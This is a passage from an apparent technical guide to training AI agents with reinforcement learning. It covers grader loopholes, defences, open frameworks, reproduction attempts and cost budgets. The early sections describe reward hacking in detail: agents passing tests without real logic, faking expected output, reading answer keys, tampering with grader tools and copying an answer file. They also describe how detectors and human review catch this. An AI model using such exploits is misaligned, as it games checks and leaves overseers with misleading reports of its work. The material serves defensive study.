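The middle column depends on a detector, a language model that checks each script for such shortcuts. Any cheating it missed would make the true gap wider. The detector runs while the builder is still working, so a flagged script counts as a failed attempt and the builder has to write another. This is cheaper than rejecting the finished task, and the team used it while building 807,693 tasks. The detector doesn't catch every fault, and the team also found vague descriptions and tests that didn't match them.

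Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, looked for loopholes in 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections. They told three leading models to pass the graders without doing the intended work. After more than 40,000 attempts, they confirmed that 331 tasks, or 18%, could be passed this way. The rate ranged from 13% to 24% across the collections. The most common method was to write a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In other cases, the models made up the expected output, read the answer key, or tampered with the tools that the grader relied on.

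The team asked the models to cheat, so the 18% figure is a better guide to the risk in training than to how often an ordinary agent would cheat. In training, any shortcut that the model finds by chance earns a reward and becomes more likely. The true share of vulnerable tasks may be higher, since the search can't have found every loophole.

### Defences

The most basic precaution is to grade the work in a second, clean sandbox. The system copies only the agent's changes to the permitted files, adds the original tests, and runs them there. Edited tests and altered system tools stay behind in the first sandbox. This requires starting another sandbox for each rollout. The method is harder to use when the task is configuring a running server, because the result is the state of the whole machine. It also doesn't catch solutions that pass the original tests without real logic, which made up about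 62% of the cheating attempts in *Terminal Wrench*.

The group should also keep the tests, reference solution and later commits out of the agent's sandbox. This is nearly free but easy to get wrong. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent had to reconstruct a news ticker from a video. Its own attempt was 37% similar to the correct text, but the answer file was in the same folder, so the agent copied the answer and got full reward.

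A few stronger tests kept out of training can show whether the model is learning the intended task. If the training reward rises but the score on those tests doesn't, the model is probably exploiting its grader. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures this exploitation more directly by planting loopholes, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, and recording how often an agent uses them. It can detect only cheating that uses the kinds of loopholes it plants.

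Language models can check the tasks before training, but their approvals are unreliable. In the audit by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 judged 36% of the Tmax terminal tasks to be sound, while the Tmax team's own reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved only 8%. Yao and colleagues then gave 120 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 without showing it GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed with 94 of the 105 rejections but only 6 of the 15 approvals. A group can fairly safely drop the tasks that a model rejects, but should keep checking the others.

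Removing bad tasks helped, but most of the improvement from RL came without it. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.5% on four terminal benchmarks before RL. It reached 17.7% after training on 3,500 randomly chosen, unscreened Tmax tasks, and 19.4% with the full method, which used 3,500 screened tasks and the penalty for repetition.

Somebody should regularly read high-reward rollouts during training. If 5% of these rollouts involve cheating, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Reading 60 rollouts costs $500, assuming each takes ten minutes and the reader is paid $50 per hour. The reader should look more closely at tasks whose solve rate suddenly jumps or whose successful rollouts are unusually short.

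A judging model can screen many more rollouts. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score honest and cheating rollouts, with the threshold set to flag 5% of the honest ones. The model caught 82% of the cheating when it was given the agents' written reasoning and 44% when it was given only commands and outputs, so an outside group should save the reasoning along with the commands. If 200 of 10,000 passing rollouts were cheating, a judge given the reasoning would catch about 165 of them but also flag 490 honest ones. A person would still have to sort out the flagged rollouts.

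The most expensive check is a blind solve, in which a person attempts the task without seeing the answer. It shows that the task is possible and exposes a grader that rejects correct work. The task with the wrong probability had such a grader, and no number of trial rollouts could have distinguished that task from a very hard one. At an assumed two hours per task and $50 per hour, blind solves for all 300 unsolved tasks in the earlier example would cost $30,000. A small group can reserve them for expert-written tasks and a sample of the rest, and drop any other task that neither its own model nor a stronger one can solve.

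## Open frameworks and the expertise they do not supply

Once a group has tasks and graders, it can train with free, open frameworks that run the whole training loop, so it doesn't have to program GRPO from scratch. But a framework can't detect that the group's PDF reader scrambles tables, or that its grader compares files badly. Finding such faults is much of the skilled work in a first project.

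### Six frameworks compared

Each framework joins a training engine to an inference engine. The training engine spreads the model over many GPUs and updates its weights. FSDP, which is part of PyTorch, and DeepSpeed, from Microsoft, split the stored weights among the GPUs and gather each layer's weights when that layer runs. Megatron, from NVIDIA, can also split the arithmetic within a layer, which suits very large models but takes more setup. The inference engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates the model's outputs during rollouts.

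The table draws on the verl and OpenRLHF documentation and two Hugging Face sources, *TRL documentation* and *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), the latter a survey of 16 libraries. The survey dates from March, so SkyRL, slime and prime-rl may have gained features since. The model sizes are examples or developers' claims, not hard limits.

| Framework | Training engine | Inference engine | Multi-turn rollouts | Asynchronous training | Largest model | Sandboxes |
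|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | FSDP, Megatron | vLLM, SGLang | Built-in tool loop, or the user's own | Yes | 671B, or 1 trillion with LoRA | Docker, Modal, E2B and three others |
| OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed, Molt | vLLM | User writes the environment's steps | Yes | Over 70B, or hundreds of billions with Molt | User's own code |
| TRL | PyTorch, DeepSpeed | vLLM | Built-in tool loop | Experimental | 20B | Through OpenEnv, OpenReward or Harbor |
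| SkyRL | FSDP, Megatron | vLLM, SGLang | Accepts outside harnesses | Yes | 397B | Modal or Daytona, through Harbor |
| slime | Megatron | SGLang | User writes the rollout function | Yes | GLM-5 | E2B in its coding example |
| prime-rl | FSDP | vLLM | Environments from a public hub | Yes | GLM-5 | Prime Intellect's own |

All six frameworks can run agents over many turns, so the choice depends mostly on the model. A mixture-of-experts model trains efficiently only if each GPU keeps its own share of the experts. Hugging Face found that most libraries built on DeepSpeed can load such a model but gather every expert for every pass, which cancels the benefit of having few active parameters. This favors verl, SkyRL, slime or prime-rl for a large mixture-of-experts model.

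LoRA support matters to a group with few GPUs. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, ordinary training of a trillion-parameter model would need 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even before generating any rollouts. According to verl, a team called Mind Lab used LoRA to train a model of that size on 64 H800s. In March, slime did not support LoRA.

A newcomer who wants to train a software agent can start from a nearly complete recipe. Uni-Agent's *Agent Reinforcement Learning* documents verl's agent layer, which includes scripts that convert the SWE-rebench tasks, train Qwen3.5-9B on them with up to 100 turns and 128,000 tokens, and test the result on SWE-bench Verified. The sample command uses two machines with eight GPUs each, and a smaller script tests the whole chain on one machine first. The user still has to supply the GPUs, a sandbox account and the settings for both. The "local"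 sandbox option runs the agent's commands directly on the host without isolation, and Uni-Agent's *Launch a Sandbox* warns that they can delete files there.

Installing and maintaining this software also takes time. Chen and colleagues spent a lot of time reinstalling one component of prime-rl because the package manager kept removing it and they couldn't work out why. They praise slime's clean design but had to learn its asynchronous modes by trial and error. Frameworks also change quickly. OpenRLHF reorganised its command-line options in version 0.10.2, so old launch scripts need converting. The verl developers moved one of their asynchronous modes to a separate repository, where it is tied to version 0.9.1, according to verl's *One-step-off training*. A group should record the exact version of every component and keep those versions fixed during a run, since the Nebius team found that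 even an upgrade that installs cleanly can change the training.

### OpenEnv, a shared interface

Each framework connects to environments in its own way, so a group that changes framework may have to rewrite the connection for every environment it owns. OpenEnv is an open-source attempt to standardise the connection. Each environment runs as a small server, and any trainer that supports OpenEnv's interface can start an episode, send actions and read the results.

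Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* shows how this works in TRL with the word game Wordle. The user writes a short Python class with a function that starts a new game and a function called "guess". TRL creates one copy of the class for each rollout and gives the model "guess" as a tool. When the model calls the tool, TRL runs the function and adds the game's reply to the text. At the end of the rollout, TRL reads the reward from the same class. A larger environment works the same way, with more functions.

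That arrangement suits new environments, but many groups already have an agent program they want to keep. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* describes two alternatives. In one, an existing harness manages the environment but the trainer still generates each turn. In the other, a complete coding agent runs as it would for a customer, with its own planning and tools, while OpenEnv records the model's output. With the second option, the group doesn't have to rebuild its agent inside the training software, and the model trains in the harness that people will later use.

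The interface does not make an environment reliable, and its default settings can cause problems for a group training on long tasks. TRL's length limit covers the entire rollout, including tool output, and the usual default is 256 to 1,024 tokens, so a coding agent would reach it after a turn or two. The free hosted environments may also refuse hundreds of simultaneous connections, so Hugging Face tells users to make their own copy before training. Hugging Face's published examples are small. Qwen3-1.7B improved at Wordle but could not win consistently, while the larger gpt-oss-20b could.

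Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, covers more of the work. It defines a task format, starts and removes the sandboxes, and runs the grader. SkyRL and TRL both accept Harbor tasks.

### Tinker and the price of a hosted trainer

A group can also pay someone else to run the GPUs. With Tinker, a service from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, the user writes the training loop and the service does the heavy computation. Chen and colleagues describe it as more cost-efficient than the training they ran themselves, which is plausible given how long their own GPUs sat idle.

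Hosted prices change often, so it helps to know the break-even point. The AppWorld run cost about $9,400 for 3.47 billion tokens:

$$\frac{\$9{,}400}{3{,}470 \text{ million tokens}} \approx \$2.71 \text{ per million tokens}$$

That figure covers generating the rollouts, training on them, and idle time. For a model of about 14 billion parameters, a hosted service is therefore cheaper if its combined charges are less than $2.71 per million tokens of finished rollouts.

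A group should check how the service charges for repeated input, because an agent's model receives the whole history again at every turn. In a 20-turn rollout that starts at 2,400 tokens and ends at 13,400, the history averages about 7,900 tokens, so the model receives about 158,000 tokens in total, or about 12 times the final length. A service that charges the full input price for all of them could cost several times what a group would expect from the price list, while one that keeps the history in memory and discounts it could be much cheaper.

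The service removes only part of the engineering, since the group must still supply its own tasks, sandboxes and graders. It also lets a group postpone the decision to rent GPUs, because a training loop written for Tinker can later run on the group's own machines through VeRL-Tinker, which the verl developers released in August 2026. SkyRL's loop is also compatible.

### Six attempts to repeat published recipes

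*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a 2026 log by the GitHub user yichuan-w, records six attempts to use this software by someone with H100s and a working knowledge of the field. Two of them clearly worked.

| Recipe | Model and GPUs | Result | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | Qwen2.5-7B, 4 H100s | 15.5% → 51% on held-out tasks | 138 of 2,492 environments would not build |
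| Search-R1 (answering questions by searching) | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 H100s | Steady improvement | A text-generation fault, since fixed |
| Echo (terminal tasks) | Qwen3-8B, 8 H100s | Plain GRPO: 25.4% → 30.8%; the new method crashed | A server error, and missing tasks |
| tau-bench (simulated shop customers) | Qwen3-4B, 4 H100s | 73.9% → 79.1%, then paused | 20 minutes per step |
| Polar (software repair) | Qwen3.5-4B, 8 H100s | Reward rose and fell; abandoned | Many software faults |
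| slime's coding-agent example | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 64 H100s in the official set-up | Never ran | No sandbox service and no tasks |

The Endless Terminals run was also cheap, at roughly $1,100. At eight to nine minutes per step, its 550 steps take about 78 hours, or roughly 310 GPU-hours at $3.49 per GPU-hour. However, the score is for tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. The log contains no result on Terminal-Bench, where models trained on this collection have gained far less.

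Missing tasks limited what the author could repeat. The Echo project trained on 8,770 tasks but left 6,170 of them unpublished, so the author put together 1,536 from other sources. The slime example came with a description of the data format but no data. The author also includes Polar, because the original used 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym and the attempt had 293. That is less convincing, since about 4,600 R2E-Gym tasks are publicly available. The real difficulty may have been storage, because the images for those 293 tasks took up about 500 gigabytes, and 4,500 would need nearly 8 terabytes.

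Software faults did more damage to the runs that started. In the Echo attempt, the trainer and the generator took turns on the same GPUs, and the run died at step 23 when the generator failed to resume. Polar had no way to detect a stuck agent, so it never stopped one. Its weight updates could wait forever for an agent to finish, and after about 60 steps the GPUs ran out of memory. The tau-bench run instead lost GPU time waiting for replies from a commercial model that played the customers. The group's own generating GPUs were almost completely idle during rollouts. Switching off that model's reasoning cut each evaluation from 5.5 minutes to 2.1, but training steps still took about 20 minutes.

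The author concludes that reinforcement learning reproduces well and that the infrastructure is the hard part. The log mostly supports this, but some of the evidence is thin. Echo's gain of 5.4 points comes from 60 test tasks with four attempts each, or about 13 extra successes in 240 attempts, which could be partly luck. Polar's failure may also be partly due to the learning settings. The author used a model one-eighth the size of the original, one-tenth of the original learning rate, and only four tasks per training step.

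The fault in Search-R1 is the most instructive because it didn't stop the run. The model was supposed to pause after writing a search request, but the inference engine let it keep writing, and the trainer then updated the model on the extra text as though it belonged there. The reward can still rise with this fault, only more slowly, so a group that watches only the reward may never notice. The fix was to add two stop markers to the settings.

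### The Mercor and SkyRL run

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a much larger project in which Mercor and the SkyRL developers looked for such faults before the main run. They trained two Qwen models to do office work for consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slides, plus email and chat. They tested the models on APEX-Agents, a public set of 480 such tasks, and trained them on 1,928 expert-written tasks that take place in different companies.

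Mercor sells those 1,928 tasks, so it benefits if readers decide that expert tasks are worth buying. It has published the training code, the trained models and the test rollouts, but a group that wants to use the code has to buy the tasks or write its own. The code adds only a handful of files to SkyRL and Harbor, which install as ordinary packages. Mercor had made similar gains earlier in the year with private training software, and this run shows that free software can produce them too.

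#### Fixing the harness

The team began by running the untrained model on the whole training set, with as many simultaneous rollouts as it planned to use in training, and tried to remove every error the model didn't cause. It set a time limit on every operation, because anything without one eventually hung. Hundreds of agents sharing one Python process kept losing their connections, so the team gave each agent its own process. The judging model's rate limit also became a problem above 800 simultaneous rollouts.

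Next the team read the failed rollouts to find the causes. The PowerPoint tool returned "None" after every command, even when the command worked. The PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Some Python packages were missing, and agents spent many turns discovering which ones they had. The team repaired the PowerPoint tool, installed the packages and pointed the model to a better PDF reader. It also shortened very long tool results, let the model retry badly formed commands, and warned it when it was running out of context.

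These changes raised the average reward of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one full pass over the training data with the old harness would have produced about the same gain. The fixes probably improved the later training too, because part of it would otherwise have gone into teaching the model to avoid broken tools.

#### Keeping the tokens exact

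The trainer needs the exact tokens the model generated. These can be hard to recover because many programs pass text between the generator and the trainer, and the same text can correspond to different tokens.

Mercor gives an example with four tokens: an opening bracket, the word "search", an opening bracket joined to "search", and a closing bracket. Suppose the model chooses the opening bracket, the word and the closing bracket as three separate tokens. If the trainer receives only the text and splits it into tokens again, it may get two, the joined one and the closing bracket. It will then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose, without crashing. In a long rollout the error can occur at every turn, because each turn's output becomes part of the next turn's input.

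The fix is to pass token IDs instead of text throughout. Mercor's team rewrote its harness to do this, which gave it the most control but took the most work. A simpler option is to have the inference engine return the token IDs with each reply, but the turns may then not form one continuous sequence, in which case the trainer has to process the rollout in several pieces. OpenRLHF already passes tokens throughout, and the SkyRL developers are building a component that will do so for any harness.

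The team also compared the log probabilities that the trainer and the generator assigned to the same tokens. An average difference below 0.03 is usually healthy. The comparison revealed a fault that appeared only when the team combined a memory-saving option, a particular kind of attention and weight updates during rollouts.

#### Overfitting 32 tasks on purpose

Before the main experiments, the team trained on 32 tasks that the untrained model sometimes completed and sometimes failed, with eight rollouts of each task per step. This was only a check that the system could learn, since one that can't memorise 32 tasks will also fail to learn from 1,928.

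The test is cheap because its twenty steps take only 5,120 rollouts, which would cost about $185 at the AppWorld price and $1,600 at DeepSWE's. It also revealed a fault in the grader that earlier checks had missed. The model learned tasks graded on its final answer much faster than tasks graded on the files it had changed, because the grader extracted and compared those files poorly. With a better comparison tool, the model learned the file-graded tasks as well.

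#### Comparing training methods

The team then tried several changes to the training method on the smaller model. It tested each version three times on all 480 benchmark tasks, because the score from a single test can be off by one to three points.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Give each task's group of rollouts equal weight, instead of each token | +3.9 points |
| Warn the agent during training when 20% of its context remains | +3.0 points |
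| Use DPPO, a different correction for stale rollouts | Within noise |
| Leave rollouts that hit the length limit out of the update | −1.5 points |
| Penalise length | None, or slightly negative |

The first change gives each task equal weight, which removes an imbalance caused by rollout length. Rollouts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, so if every token counted equally, a task with the longest rollouts could have 64 times the influence of one with the shortest.

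The sizes of the two gains are less certain than they look. The guide attributes both to a comparison between the same two runs, so at least one of the numbers or run labels must be wrong. The team also chose its final settings by their scores on the benchmark it later used for the main result. That can inflate the result slightly, but hardly by enough to explain an 11-point gain.

#### The large run

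With those settings, the share of the benchmark that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B solved rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The smaller model improved by a similar amount and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the best commercial models a year earlier. The larger run used 12 machines to generate rollouts and 8 to train. At eight GPUs per machine, that cluster would rent for about $13,400 per day.

Most of the improvement remained when the team tested both models in OpenCode, a different harness where the agent has no special office tools and has to write code instead. The smaller model's improvement carried over better, probably because the model had come to rely on writing code during training. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also rose, and those on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not change measurably.

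Mercor concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data, since the best single change to the method added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the team never trained on a different set of tasks, so the experiment can't measure how much these tasks contributed. Repairing the harness added about six points, more than any single change to the algorithm.

### How many people, and for how long

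Few projects disclose their staffing. The SERA team, which used only imitation learning, had five people. Mercor names seven contributors and mentions others. Several of them build SkyRL, so they knew the software better than a customer would.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, is at the upper end. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten authors and credits five contractors for work on data and tools. After its early attempts at agentic RL, Kevin-32B and SWE-grep, the company was by then training on thousands of GPUs, and its training steps had become six times faster in three months. The team says it gets training working first and makes it fast later. A small group can often skip the speed work, because doubling the speed of a run that costs $10,000 in GPU time saves $5,000, which pays for little more than a week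 of an engineer's work.

These accounts list names but not hours, so the next table is a rough judgement based on the steps the projects describe. It assumes at least one person in the group has trained models on several GPUs before. The second column is for a group that adapts an existing application or writes a few hundred tasks of its own.

| Work | Repeat a public recipe | Train on new tasks |
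|---|---|---|
| Install the framework and run its example | 1–2 person-weeks | 2–3 |
| Prepare tasks, graders and sandboxes | 1–3 | 8–16 |
| Remove errors and read rollouts | 1–3 | 4–8 |
| Tune the system and overfit a few tasks | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Main runs, including failures | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Final tests | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| Total | 7–16 | 22–40 |

At $100 per hour and 40 hours per week, labor costs $28,000 to $64,000 for the first column and $88,000 to $160,000 for the second. Two people could repeat a recipe in two to three months, including waits for runs. Three people could train on new tasks in about three to five months. In both cases people would probably cost more than GPUs, since the DeepSWE run comes to about $32,000 at the same rental price. A university that pays its students less will spend less, but the work will take just as long.

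### What coding agents can take over

Coding agents already do some of this work well. Mercor's team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one night to find the fastest Megatron settings, a search over many combinations of ways to split a model across GPUs. The team also had agents search the rollouts for patterns, such as a tool that failed unusually often. In the reproduction log, Claude Code's explanation of the slime example was enough to show what was missing, without any training. Uni-Agent suggests giving an AI assistant the instructions for building a tool image.

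A program can measure the results of these jobs, such as training speed or a failure rate. Agents are less dependable where the measurement may be wrong. An agent told to make training faster might combine the options that produced Mercor's hidden fault, and the speed would look excellent. An agent can compare the trainer's and generator's probabilities after each change, but a person has to know to ask for the comparison.

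Judging the trained agent also still requires people. Baronio and colleagues read hundreds of rollouts by hand to check their test scores, and found faults in the test set-up, including graders that ran out of memory. They also found the new model tiresome to use. It had learned to search code with complicated shell commands, which helped it finish tasks faster but meant that users had to approve a command every 10 to 20 seconds. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, 11% higher than its predecessor's, did not reflect this problem.

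Some obstacles are administrative. Chen and colleagues lost many runs to credit and sandbox quotas. An agent can check these quotas before launch, but a person with authority over the account has to raise them.

If coding agents did all of the installation and tuning in the table, they would save about a quarter of the work of repeating a recipe and less than a fifth of the work of training on new tasks. To save more, they would also have to prepare tasks and read rollouts. Agents can already do a first pass of both, and the models available in late 2026 are stronger than those that Cognition and Mercor had. The savings there depend on how much of the agents' work a group is willing to leave unchecked.

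## Three worked budgets

Training a small terminal agent costs an outside group about $30,000 to $116,000 in total. A coding agent with 35 billion parameters costs $52,000 to $129,000. A model of about 400 billion parameters, trained on office tasks written by experts, costs $0.5 million to $4.7 million. Staff is the largest expense in the two smaller projects, and the tasks are the largest in the office project.

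| Cost | 9B terminal agent | 35B coding agent | 397B office agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time, one run | $800–$13,800 | $5,800–$14,400 | $9,100–$135,000 | Published run times for the terminal agent, an untested estimate for the coding agent, an assumed run length for the office agent |
| Sandboxes, one run | $0–$3,150 | $300–$1,400 | $2,100–$18,600 | Published prices, with assumed running times for the coding and office agents |
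| Environments and tasks | $0 | $0 | $400,000–$4,000,000 | Free collections, or the published price range |
| Reward checking | $0–$900 | $0–$2,000 | $500–$47,500 | Assumed amounts of checking |
| Failed runs and evaluation | $800–$33,900 | $6,200–$31,600 | $11,700–$322,000 | Assumed: one extra run (low) or two (high) |
| Staff | $28,000–$64,000 | $40,000–$80,000 | $88,000–$160,000 | Estimated weeks at an assumed $100 per hour |
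| Total | $30,000–$116,000 | $52,000–$129,000 | $511,000–$4,683,000 | |

The cost of the extra runs includes their sandboxes and any judging. Staff time includes reading rollouts and preparing tasks. The budgets exclude storage, which should cost a few hundred dollars for the coding agent, based on OpenSWE's bill.

All three budgets price an H100 at $2.74 to $4.50 per hour. The low figure comes from a mid-October index of actual transactions, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. The high figure is what the cloud company Nebius has charged since October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Prices can change a lot between planning a run and starting it. On one exchange they rose 22% in the month to early September, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형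 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

Amazon's list price is higher still, at $6.88, and paying it would raise the high GPU figures by about half. *AIProver* (2026), a study of mathematical proof agents, uses that price and charges each system for its whole three-day reservation, including any idle hours.

### A terminal agent on one machine

The low figure comes from the repeat of Endless Terminals in *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, which took about 310 GPU-hours on four H100s. Renting eight GPUs would not necessarily halve the time. The log's author found that steps in such recipes take about 8 to 17 minutes however many GPUs there are, because the rollouts spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish. A group with an eight-GPU machine could run two experiments side by side. Renting the machine for 78 hours would cost about $1,700, which covers both the main run and the extra run in the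 low budget. The machine's CPUs can run the sandboxes.

This budget buys a demonstration more than a useful agent. Gandhi and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%, or about one more task out of 89.

The high budget pays for the Tmax recipe, which raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 21% to 33% on that benchmark. Ivison and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps, with 8 tasks per step and 32 rollouts per task, for a total of 128,000 rollouts. Training took one to two days on eight machines, so it would take 8 to 16 days on one if speed is proportional to the number of GPUs. A single machine might also be unable to run 256 sandboxes at once, so the budget includes their estimate of $3,150 for a commercial service to run them, or about 2.5 cents per rollout. The $900 for reward checking covers eight trial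 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks.

Most groups' costs should fall between these figures. In the logged attempt to repeat Echo, an 8-billion-parameter model took about 17 minutes per step on eight H100s, with 256 rollouts of up to 16 turns. At that speed, 500 steps would take six days and cost $3,100 to $5,100.

The allowance for two extra runs may be generous. The Tmax team tested its model every 100 steps and kept the version that scored best on an easier benchmark, so even a run that collapses late can produce a usable model.

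### The slime coding agent

The reproduction log prices the training run in *slime coding_agent_rl* (2026) without carrying it out. The official script trains Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, on 64 H100s. Each step has 8 tasks with 8 rollouts each, so 100 steps make 6,400 rollouts. The agent program is Claude Code, but the script sends Claude Code's requests to the model being trained, so there is no bill from Anthropic. Each rollout needs two sandboxes, one for the agent and a clean one for the tests.

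#### GPU time

The June costing allows 33 to 50 hours, which corresponds to 20 to 30 minutes per step:

$$64 \text{ GPUs} \times 33\text{–}50 \text{ hours} \approx 2{,}130\text{–}3{,}200 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At the June price of $2.50, that comes to $5,300 to $8,000. The author gives a looser range of $5,000 to $10,000. Late-2026 prices raise the calculated range to $5,800 to $14,400.

The step time is plausible. Uni-Agent reports that 200 steps of agent training on eight A100 machines took 95.6 hours (29 minutes per step), or 45.8 hours (14 minutes per step) when unfinished rollouts could continue into a later step. But the slime run could take longer than 50 hours. The script gives the agent up to 30 minutes, the costing allows another 10 for the tests, and the GPUs update the weights only after that. If every step reached both limits, the run would take 67 hours, not counting the updates.

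#### The sandbox bill

The costing assumes sandboxes with 4 processor cores and 8 gibibytes of memory from E2B, a commercial service. E2B charges $0.0504 per core and $0.0162 per gibibyte for each hour:

$$4 \times \$0.0504 + 8 \times \$0.0162 \approx \$0.33 \text{ per hour}$$

| Total sandbox time per rollout | Cost per rollout | Cost of 6,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 520 seconds (agents finish quickly) | $0.05 | $300 |
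| 1,140 seconds | $0.10 | $700 |
| 2,400 seconds (both time limits reached) | $0.22 | $1,400 |

These rates match the ones in the June costing, so the bill has not changed. E2B charges for the resources a sandbox reserves, even while it is idle between the model's commands. Halving the cores and memory would therefore halve the bill, provided the tests still run.

The plan that allows custom sandbox sizes costs another $150 per month and includes 100 concurrent sandboxes. That is enough for 64 rollouts if the system deletes each agent's sandbox before starting its test sandbox. Otherwise the run could need 128 at once.

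#### Why 64 GPUs is too many

The official set-up has one GPU for every rollout in a step. Each rollout therefore uses 20 to 30 GPU-minutes, compared with about five in the DeepSWE run, whose model had ten times as many active parameters. Most of slime's GPUs are probably nearly idle while the agents work. If each rollout used as much GPU time as in the DeepSWE run, all 6,400 would take about 570 GPU-hours and cost $1,600 to $2,600.

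The author says the large cluster makes steps faster and provides enough memory to train on rollouts of 96,000 tokens. Uni-Agent's launch script for a similar 35-billion-parameter model uses 16 GPUs. The author also outlines an eight-GPU version of slime with a 32,000-token context and 4 tasks per step, each with 4 rollouts. The costs below assume that its steps also take 20 to 30 minutes.

| Version | Rollouts | GPU-hours | GPU cost | Sandboxes |
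|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GPUs, 100 steps | 6,400 | 2,130–3,200 | $5,800–$14,400 | $300–$1,400 |
| 8 GPUs, 100 steps | 1,600 | 270–400 | $700–$1,800 | $80–$350 |
| 8 GPUs, 400 steps | 6,400 | 1,070–1,600 | $2,900–$7,200 | $300–$1,400 |

The 400-step version halves the GPU cost for the same number of rollouts, but it takes six to eight days. It also uses smaller groups, which more often contain only successes or only failures. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, this happens in 41% of groups of four, compared with 17% of groups of eight. Groups of four therefore need about 1.4 times as many rollouts to produce the same number from groups with mixed results, which reduces the saving from 50% to about 30%. Many coding rollouts will also not fit in 32,000 tokens.

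This version would lower the total budget only to between $46,000 and $108,000, because staff costs stay the same. The group has to convert a public task collection to the script's format. The author expects this to take only 30 to 50 lines of code, but the sandbox service also needs access to every task's image. The budget therefore allows 10 to 20 person-weeks, a little more than for a recipe that includes its tasks. The high figure also includes $2,000 to strengthen the tests for 800 tasks, the most that 100 steps can use.

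#### A hundred steps is a short run

FriendliAI's *Why harness-native training* reports that an earlier model of the same size improved from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Its training made three passes over 2,699 tasks, or about 8,100 groups of rollouts. The slime script generates 800 groups in 100 steps. Generating 8,100 would take about 1,000 steps, which would cost $58,000 to $144,000 in GPU time for one run on the official set-up. A team that wants a comparable gain should fix the idle GPUs before extending the run.

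### A 397B model and 2,000 expert tasks

Mercor's guide to its 397-billion-parameter run gives the cluster size but not how long the run took, so the GPU figure depends on two assumptions. Each step used 16 tasks with 16 rollouts each, so one pass over 2,000 tasks takes 125 steps. The low budget pays for one pass and the high budget for three.

The other assumption is that a step takes 10 to 30 minutes. Mercor ran up to 300 rollouts at once and used 256 per step. If the trainer keeps up and discards nothing, a step takes about 85% as long as an average rollout:

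$$\frac{256}{300} \approx 0.85$$

Steps of 10 to 30 minutes therefore correspond to rollouts of about 12 to 35 minutes, which seems reasonable for tasks with dozens of documents. With eight GPUs in each of Mercor's 20 machines, the run uses 3,300 to 30,000 GPU-hours.

Specialists can use fewer GPU-hours per step than this budget's low figure. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports steps of under five minutes for GLM-5, a larger model, with 256 rollouts on 28 machines with H200 GPUs. That is at most 19 GPU-hours per step, compared with 27 to 80 in this budget. However, Prime Intellect wrote the training software and trained on coding tasks, which don't need a model to judge the results.

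The number of GPUs is not excessive, since NVIDIA's recipe for the same model uses 256. Training the model takes about 6.4 terabytes of memory by the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, but the 64 GPUs in Mercor's trainer would hold only 5.1 terabytes if they were 80-gigabyte H100s. The group would then have to keep some of the data in CPU memory or rent H200s, which cost 20% more at Nebius.

Sandboxes cost $2,100 to $18,600 if 300 run throughout at slime's hourly price. Together AI lists the judging model, *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, at $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens. A judge that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 1.6 cents per rollout, and one that reads 100,000 and writes 5,000 costs 7.8 cents. Judging therefore costs $500 for one pass at the lower rate and $7,500 for three passes at the higher rate. The high budget adds $40,000 for experts to solve 100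 of the tasks without seeing the answers, at four hours per task.

All of this is small next to the cost of the tasks, which is $400,000 at $200 each and $4 million at $2,000 each. Tasks make up 78% of the low total and 85% of the high one. The runs cost more than the tasks only when cheap tasks are combined with an expensive run. That budget totals about $1.1 million, with 45% going to the runs and 37% to the tasks.

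A group may pay less if it buys a ready-made collection, such as Mercor's, instead of exclusive tasks. It may also need fewer tasks. In January, Mercor nearly doubled another open-weight model's score on the same benchmark with under 1,000 tasks. Halving the number of tasks would save $200,000 to $2 million, more than the GPU bill for the main run.

### What changes the totals

The next table shows how much each change would add to the low and high totals. It assumes that doubling rollout length doubles the cost of a run. For very long rollouts, the GPU cost would rise faster than that.

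| Change | 9B terminal agent | 35B coding agent | 397B office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts twice as long | +$1,700 to +$51,000 | +$12,000 to +$47,000 | +$23,000 to +$483,000 |
| Groups twice as large | +$1,700 to +$51,000 | +$600 to +$4,200 | +$23,000 to +$483,000 |
| One more full run | +$800 to +$17,000 | +$6,200 to +$16,000 | +$12,000 to +$161,000 |
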